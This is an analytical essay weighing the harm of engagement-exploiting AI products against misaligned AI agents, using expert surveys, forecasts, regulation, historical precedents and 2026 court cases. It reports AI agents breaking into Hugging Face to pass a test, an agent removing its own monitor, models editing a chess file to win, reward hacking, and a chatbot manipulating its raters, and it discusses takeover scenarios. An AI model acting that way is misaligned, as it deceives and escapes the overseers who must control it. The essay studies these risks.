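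The highest level on the scale, catastrophe, is also very broad, since it covers both a million deaths and $100 billion in financial damage. At the American valuation of $10 million a life, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. One expert took that threshold to be $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and argued that AI scams had already passed it. Someone who reads the scale this way can report a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

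Allcott and colleagues estimate that Americans lose $20.3 billion a year by overusing phones and social media, which on the same reading would also reach $100 billion within five years. But their figure measures lost welfare in dollars, whereas the scale measures financial losses. Losing $50 to a scam would count towards the threshold, but losing an evening that the same person would have paid $50 to get back wouldn't.

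The highest level also includes both a million deaths and human extinction, and the difference between them decided the ranking in the earlier break-even example. Nobody asked the experts how large a catastrophe they expected. If one in 100 of the misalignment catastrophes they had in mind would kill everyone, their 17% estimate would imply a 0.17% chance of extinction within five years, well above the 0.03% over a decade at which the two threats were equally bad. If none could kill more than a few million people, exploitation could still be worse.

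### Who answered, and when

The study had 125 participants with expertise in misalignment, 111 in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency. These groups may overlap only slightly, so comparing two risks can mean comparing two sets of people's opinions. People who have spent years studying a danger usually think it is serious, and the study does not correct for experts in one field being more pessimistic than those in another. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, of whom 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. Both routes probably favoured people who were already worried.

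Averages can also hide deep disagreement. If a fifth of the panel gave misalignment an 80% chance of catastrophe and everyone else gave it 1%, the average would be about 17%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. In their comments on misalignment, some experts thought AI systems had already demonstrated deception and that pragmatic safeguards would do little to contain it, while others denied that these systems had goals at all. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe, and that disagreement was larger for risks without historical precedents, including misalignment.

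The survey ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One participant had written that AI tools weren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The attack might change that participant's mind, though others might point to the limited damage or to the safeguards that OpenAI added afterwards. The survey also came before the experiments and chat-log studies of 2026 that most clearly show how chatbots harm their users. It is therefore out of date on both threats, and it isn't obvious which estimate newer evidence would raise more.

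### Forecasters give lower numbers

Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, though no one's accuracy at predicting human extinction has been tested. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters put it at about 0.4%.

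Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. These are far lower than 17%, but they mostly concern a much worse event, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths instead of one million, so both sets of numbers could be right. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This is only partly reassuring, because a platform estimate could be as low as 1.7% and still be within a factor of ten of 17%.

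In the earlier example, exploitation would destroy 50 million life-years over five years. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would destroy 32 billion, so the expected losses are equal if its probability is about 0.16%, which is within the range of the tournament forecasts. Exploitation would rank higher only if the probability were below that figure. But the forecasts include deaths from people misusing AI, so the part due to misaligned agents must be smaller.

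The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a broader population, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Most of them don't specialize in risk. In its 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave advanced AI at least a 10% chance of leading to human extinction or something equally bad.

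The same people can give both kinds of answer because concern and probability are different measures. A researcher might be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are already spreading, yet give extinction a 10% chance, which would make it by far the greater expected harm. The manipulation in question is also mainly political, so high concern about it doesn't imply that researchers worry about an app trying to sell a subscription.

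### Two different kinds of disagreement

More evidence won't necessarily make experts agree, because their disagreements aren't always about evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break each argument into premises and sort these into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for root disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement between the two speakers.

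The table compares how often three types of premise appeared with how often they were the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises (%) | Existential risk: share of roots (%) | Relationships: share of premises (%) | Relationships: share of roots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6 | 40.1 | 24.0 | 42.3 |
| Forecasts | 10.7 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Present facts | 38.6 | 19.0 | 34.2 | 6.9 |

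Arguments about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from one that went wrong.

Arguments about AI's effect on human relationships relied less on forecasts and, apparently, more on values. Values accounted for 33.4% of disagreements on this topic, compared with 25.6% of premises. Definitions were also somewhat overrepresented among disagreements. But the podcast contained only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions on this topic, and neither difference is statistically significant. Causes were again the largest source of disagreement, so better experiments would help with both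 debates.

Experiments would help less with a dispute like the one between Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda argues that conversational AI can make people less lonely, and that developers can improve it by measuring how users feel. Huberman thinks contact with real people is better, so for him a lower loneliness score doesn't show that someone has what they need. Because he doesn't challenge her measurements, a trial of Replika could prove Kuyda right about loneliness without giving him any reason to change his mind.

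Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about relationships directly contradicted each other in only 26% of pairs, compared with 82% for existential risk. Both speakers could be right if, for example, one was thinking of a housebound widower and the other of a teenager who has stopped seeing her friends.

The findings come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and language models did most of the classification. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. But the result for existential risk fits an earlier project in which opposing experts discussed their disagreements for months. That project also traced the dispute more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to morality. Its participants' views still barely converged, which can happen when the decisive evidence lies in the future.

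The debate about relationships also differs somewhat from the debate about exploitation, since a companion could weaken friendships without any company profiting from it. Some of the evidence on exploitation doesn't depend on one's view of artificial friendship. For example, when people stayed after a chatbot's manipulative goodbye and then repeated that they wanted to leave, Kuyda and Huberman could agree that the chatbot had got in those people's way.

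Ranking the two threats still requires both kinds of judgment. Two people could agree on the chance that agents will escape human control and on every measured effect of companion chatbots, but still rank the threats differently. One might believe that a society of contented people with no human friends has suffered an enormous loss, while the other believes it has only changed.

### What companies prepare for

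MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary of the Delphi study, points out that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Misalignment, at 17%, would clearly qualify. The leading AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on extreme harms, though more on weapons and hacking than on misalignment.

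OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It is meant for harms that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and left it to other policies. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise set its thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation and expanded its treatment of models that might resist human control. The manipulation threshold concerns people misusing a model to change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high, so a bedtime conversation with a chatbot would fall far below it.

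These companies deal with exploitation elsewhere, so it doesn't follow that they think it is harmless. After an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a launch. But a company can write these rules however it likes and change them when they become expensive. The frameworks for extreme harms have the same weakness. As an example of how self-regulation can fail, Saeri and colleagues cite *Time*'s report that Anthropic dropped its flagship safety pledge in 2026.

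Experts in the Delphi study thought users and the public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and governments were the most responsible for reducing them. One expert on overreliance put more of the blame on companies that build products with other firms' models. These companies can ignore methods that reduce dependence, and often have a commercial reason to. A framework that binds only the model's developer wouldn't stop them.

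### What the law prohibits

The European Union treats both threats as serious but regulates them differently. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess: loss of control, harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

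The EU's AI Act also bans some exploitation outright. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending to manipulate anyone, if its system has that effect. The lonely man would still struggle to rely on the rule, since a court might not regard lost sleep and a neglected friendship as significant harm.

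California has separate laws for the two threats, and both took effect in January 2026. One requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The other requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including a model that escapes its developer's control. That law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, far below the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths.

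A ban doesn't necessarily mean that legislators rank a harm above one for which they only require companies to publish plans, because it is easier to ban something they can describe. They can require a company to remind a child to take a break, but they can't usefully order that an AI system have no unintended goals when its developer doesn't know how to check for them.

### What laboratories study

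Research priorities also imply a ranking. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading AI companies and American universities. They found company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. They also found gaps in research on what happens after release, including the persuasive and addictive features of AI products.

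Companies may study those features without publishing the results. A paper showing that a chatbot keeps vulnerable people awake could help those people sue the company, while research on making agents follow instructions could help it sell agents. More of the published research would therefore be about misalignment, even if a company's own researchers thought exploitation was doing more harm.

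## Which framing has predicted harm better

Surveys and research budgets show what people expect from AI, not whether they are right. Some warnings about both threats are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### What each framing leads us to expect

| | Exploitation of wants | Misaligned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Users, especially those with weak self-control or in crisis | Anyone an agent can reach, including people who never used it |
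| How often | Every day, across large populations | Small failures often, a catastrophe perhaps once |
| How badly | Mildly for most, severely for a few | Anything from a data breach to extinction |
| How soon | Within months or years of a product's spread | As agents gain skill and access, with no fixed date |
| What would count against it | People do no worse with a product tuned for engagement than with the same product untuned | Failures become rarer and milder as agents become more capable |

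Both framings could be right, so a lonely man staying up late using a companion app is no evidence that AI agents are safe. An observation supports a framing only if we would have been less likely to see it if the framing were wrong. Rising revenue from companion apps is therefore weak evidence of exploitation, because good products also sell.

### Early warnings about irresistible products

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, better known for arguing that misaligned AI would kill everyone, wrote about superstimuli. These are products that trigger an evolved desire more strongly than anything in nature. A candy bar contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food our distant ancestors could find, so it appeals to tastes that once led people to healthy food. Yudkowsky thought video games worked similarly, and noted that at least three people had died after playing online for days without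 rest.

He acknowledged that the market might stop short of this, since players who lose their jobs can't pay their subscriptions and a company might prefer them merely to have fun. But he expected competition to push games further, and warned that the problem could get "a lot worse". A company that made its game 5% more addictive, he argued, might take half of a rival's customers.

He was right about the kind of harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2019, and the students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok are in much the position he described. Deaths from gaming marathons are still rare enough to make the news, though. He also gave no date, and "a lot worse" could mean anything from more wasted evenings to a public health disaster.

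Yudkowsky also speculated that the populations of advanced societies might collapse because the market keeps offering things more tempting than raising children. American fertility fell from about 2.1 children per woman in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024, but housing costs and later marriage also affect fertility, and nobody knows how much screens contributed, so the decline doesn't show that he was right.

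*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) came closer to describing today's products. Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo could easily imagine chatbots with millions of daily users, constantly tuned for engagement, which somebody could then retrain to promote an ideology or discredit a conspiracy theory. ChatGPT alone reached hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years of its launch.

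The prediction about persuasion also holds up, though persuasion sometimes has good effects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had about 2,200 people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In the chat logs of delusional users, a chatbot's agreement had the opposite effect and strengthened false beliefs.

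Kokotajlo, who labelled his post speculation, expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that society would become somewhat worse at working out what is true. We can't score this forecast because there is no agreed measure of how well a society does that. He also expected persuasion tools to leave the world with fewer and stronger ideologies. There is no clear sign of this so far, but he gave no deadline.

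### Early warnings about agents that cheat

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro made the much bolder prediction that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being switched off, break into other machines, copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Taken literally, this prediction was wrong about chess. Engines that can beat any human have run on home computers for years without trying to break into anything, because they can only consider chess moves. Language models can consider other ways to win. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research told models to win against a powerful chess engine, and some of them edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

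The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into other machines because access looked useful for passing a test, which fits Omohundro's reasoning well. In October, an OpenAI agent also removed its own monitor, a step towards resisting control. The main accounts of the 2026 breaches don't describe agents copying themselves to survive a shutdown, so that part of Omohundro's prediction remains unconfirmed outside tests.

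In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues used a cleaning robot to explain reward hacking. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans might make new messes to clean. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and thought it might become more severe when agents act over longer periods. They also warned that an agent whose reward comes from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

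People worried about misalignment predicted a good deal of what has happened. OpenAI's agents cheated on long, complex tasks, and the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up ratings learned to manipulate the simulated users who gave the ratings. The second case is also a commercial harm.

The paper did worse at predicting harm from systems that only give advice. Amodei and colleagues judged that a system that outputs recommendations typically has limited potential to cause harm, compared with one that controls machinery. They also expected companies to catch a badly designed advertising system in testing, or to replace it when poor results cost them some revenue. That check depends on the company losing money, so it doesn't stop a profitable recommendation system that harms its users' sleep.

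The omission follows partly from the paper's definition of an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system built for some other purpose. A companion app that raises revenue as planned isn't an accident in this sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases and looks for what existing frameworks miss about them.

The forecast that reward hacking would become "more common" is also hard to score. Reported incidents have multiplied, but so has the number of agents. If companies run a thousand times as many agents and each is as likely to hack its reward as before, there will be a thousand times as many incidents. Nobody measured a rate in 2016 that we could compare with today's.

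### Kind, timing and scale

| Prediction | Kind of harm | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2007) | Right | No date given | Too vague to score |
| Omohundro (2008) | Right about break-ins, wrong about chess engines | No date given | No size given |
| Amodei and colleagues | Right about cheating, too relaxed about recommendations | Direction only | No size given |
| Kokotajlo | Right about chatbots, unclear about ideologies | Before human-level AI, with no year | No agreed measure |

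The scores for kind of harm look similar, but some of these predictions were much riskier than others. Suppose that in 2007 a well-informed person with no particular theory would have given a 90% chance that entertainment would become more compelling and harm some of its customers, and a 5% chance that software would one day break into a company to learn how a test was marked. A theory that made the first outcome certain would gain support by a factor of only 1.1 when it happened, while one that made the second certain would gain support by a factor of 20.

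Those percentages are invented, and Omohundro's theory didn't make the July attack certain. Still, the misalignment framing deserves more credit for predicting something strange. The credit is for the claim that capable agents will break rules to reach their goals. The further claim that such agents will eventually overpower humanity hasn't been tested, and Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside because they thought it led to needlessly speculative discussion.

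Credit for these predictions should go to the framings rather than the people, because Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, who wrote the two warnings about irresistible products, both worry more about misaligned AI. The four predictions are also well known and were chosen years later, so they will look better than a random sample of predictions from the time.

A few forecasts have dates. In 2017 Yudkowsky took $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet covers a period that ends in September 2027. But he said only that a more capable swarm with similar faults could do it, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't happen by then.

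### Does tobacco show what exploitation can do?

Tobacco is a catastrophic precedent for the exploitation framing. The WHO attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to it, including about 1.6 million among non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. Cigarette companies profited from people's desire to smoke, even though most American smokers say they would like to quit.

Deaths from smoking don't show that a product that works on attention or attachment could do the same harm. Nicotine keeps people smoking, but the smoke causes most of the deaths. A chatbot might be as hard to give up as cigarettes, but it contains nothing like tar, so it would have to cause deaths in other ways.

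Suicide and isolation are the most obvious ways AI products could cause deaths. The WHO counts about 727,000 suicides a year and links about 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness. Even if AI products caused all of these deaths and the two figures didn't overlap, the total would be about 1.6 million, less than a quarter of tobacco's toll. Lost sleep and lack of exercise could add to it, but people also stayed up late and sat still watching television.

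Exploitation could still cause a million deaths, but much more slowly. If AI products raised both figures by 10%, they would cause about 160,000 deaths a year and pass a million in just over six years. There is no good evidence of an effect that large. The global suicide rate fell by about a third between 2000 and 2021, while smartphones spread. Other changes, such as bans on toxic pesticides, could have lowered the rate and hidden some harm from phones.

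Tobacco shows how long a product's harm can take to appear. Cigarettes became popular early in the twentieth century, but researchers didn't publish strong evidence linking them to lung cancer until 1950, because the disease takes decades to develop. A regulator in 1925 would have found little to worry about in the death statistics. Companion chatbots have had a mass audience for only a few years, and a child who practises friendship mainly with a chatbot might not show the effects until adulthood.

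### Social media and the meaning of a small effect

Social media is the closer precedent because it also depends on holding people's attention, but researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. The share of American adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to about 20% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others blame smartphones and social media for much of the rise. Critics point out that other things also changed, including how readily teenagers report distress. By 2024 the share had fallen to about 15%, even though teenagers had not given up their phones.

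In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. This correlation could overstate technology's effect if unhappy teenagers use their phones more, or understate it if sociable teenagers do.

Studies that come closer to identifying a cause give strikingly similar numbers:

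| Study | What it compared | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) | Adults paid to leave Facebook for four weeks with those who stayed | 0.09 |
| *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) | American colleges before and after Facebook arrived | 0.085 |
| *Do social media experiments prove a link with mental health?* (2024) | Average of 27 experiments | 0.088, not clearly different from zero |

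Braghieri, Levy and Makarin concluded from their college study that Facebook harmed students' mental health, while Christopher Ferguson averaged the experiments and concluded that they don't show harm. Their estimates of the effect are nearly the same but differ in precision. People who accept the number can also disagree about whether an effect of that size matters.

A rough calculation shows why it might. Suppose distress follows a bell curve and 8% of teenagers are above the threshold for depression. Moving everyone 0.085 standard deviations towards distress puts 9.3% above it. Among 25 million American teenagers, that is more than 300,000 additional cases, but only about a ninth of the rise from 8% to 20%. Both sides could therefore be partly right, because social media could be doing a lot of damage without being the main reason teenagers became more depressed.

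The true figure could be larger. The college study covered Facebook's first years, before it had an app or an endless feed of videos. Experiments in which one person leaves a platform also miss any harm caused by everyone else staying. But people who agree to give up social media for a study usually know what the researchers hope to find, which may influence how they say they feel.

### What courts decided in 2026

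In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube since she was six and Instagram since she was 11. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew the designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Her case was the first of more than 1,500 similar cases to go to trial.

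The companies said there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. They pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that the jury had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the apps had created them.

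That question differs from the one researchers study. An app could make little difference to the average teenager and a large difference to a girl who was already being abused. The verdict is therefore compatible with an average effect of 0.09, and we can't infer from it how many people resemble Kaley. The internal documents are better evidence about the companies' motives. KIOS reports that one described recruiting children before their teens as the way to win teenagers.

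In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by July Meta was appealing (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). The companies then avoided further verdicts in the Los Angeles test cases. The next two plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and on 2 November Snap settled with two more during jury selection (CNA, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*).

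The largest sum for harm to young users also came without a verdict, when Meta settled lawsuits brought by nearly every American state on 26 August. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) values the deal at $17.1 billion. CNA gives a maximum of $18 billion, $5 billion of which depends on similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. That maximum is less than the $20.3 billion that Allcott and colleagues estimate American adults lose to overuse in one year.

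But the size of a settlement partly reflects what a company would pay to avoid a trial, where its executives may have to testify and its documents may become public. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) mentions both advantages of settling.

Some of the other penalties provide little evidence about whether platforms exploit attention, because they concern different wrongs. New Mexico won a combined $942 million from Meta over harms to children, in a case about sexual predators and misleading claims of safety. A separate $25 billion order concerned the use of people's data.

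The Los Angeles case also concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, which don't require AI. The case strongly supports the idea that a company will keep a profitable feature despite signs of harm, but it is weaker support for the idea that AI will make the harm much worse.

### Why misaligned agents have no close precedent

The nearest technical precedent for a misaligned agent may be the Morris worm, a program that a student released in November 1988. It copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended, and slowed or disabled about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet. He hadn't wanted this damage and couldn't easily stop it. But the worm could use only the few methods he had written into it, so engineers could block it permanently once they understood them. An agent that can find new security flaws could respond to a fix by exploiting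 a different flaw.

People who expect an AI takeover sometimes cite conquests as precedents instead. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. His force had better weapons and could plan, but it had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The Spaniards could also eat the local food and live in the captured city, whereas an AI agent might still depend on people for its electricity.

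The argument requires something that can both copy itself and understand a great deal. The worm could do only the first, and the conquerors only the second. So the answer depends heavily on which comparison we choose. Almost no new technology has threatened to wipe out humanity, which suggests a tiny probability of extinction, but many animals have died out after a more intelligent species arrived, which suggests a much larger one.

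The exploitation framing has an advantage here because we can estimate the likely size of the harm from similar products. We can't do that for misaligned agents, but the lack of a precedent doesn't make the risk zero, since nuclear weapons had no close precedent in 1944 either.

### What quiet years can and cannot tell us

No AI agent has caused a catastrophe, but each year without one is only weak evidence of safety. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 0.95³, or 86%, compared with 100% if there were no risk. Three such years are therefore only 1.17 times as likely with no risk as with a 5% risk. Someone who initially thought the two equally probable would now give the 5% view a 46% chance.

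| Yearly risk | Chance of three quiet years | Factor in favour of "no risk" | Quiet years needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 1.03 | about 230 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.17 | about 45 |
| 20% | 51% | 1.95 | about 10 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8 | about 3 |

The quiet years since 2023 are strong evidence against a 50% risk each year, but almost no evidence about the much smaller risks that could decide the ranking. If the risk were at the earlier break-even figure of 0.03% a decade, it would take about 77,000 quiet years for the evidence to favor zero risk over that figure by a factor of 10.

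The table also holds only if the risk stays constant over time. Most people who expect a takeover think it depends on agents more capable than today's, so they would have predicted no takeover by now as confidently as a sceptic would. Its absence so far is therefore not evidence for or against their view. They have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether each generation of agents hides its actions more skilfully. In the case of extinction, nobody would be left to record a failed prediction.

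The size of frequent harms can be measured much sooner. Suppose a chatbot triggers a psychotic episode in one user in 10,000 each year, or about 100 in a million users. If another 200 of those users would have had an episode anyway, a health service would see 300 cases, compared with 200 among a million similar people who don't use the chatbot. Chance would typically change the difference by only about 22 cases, so an excess of 100 would be noticeable within a year.

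As in the studies of loneliness, it is hard to find similar people to compare. A company could solve this by introducing a change, such as a less flattering model, to randomly chosen users first and letting independent researchers compare both groups' anonymized health records a year later. The comparison would still miss a harm that took 20 years to appear.
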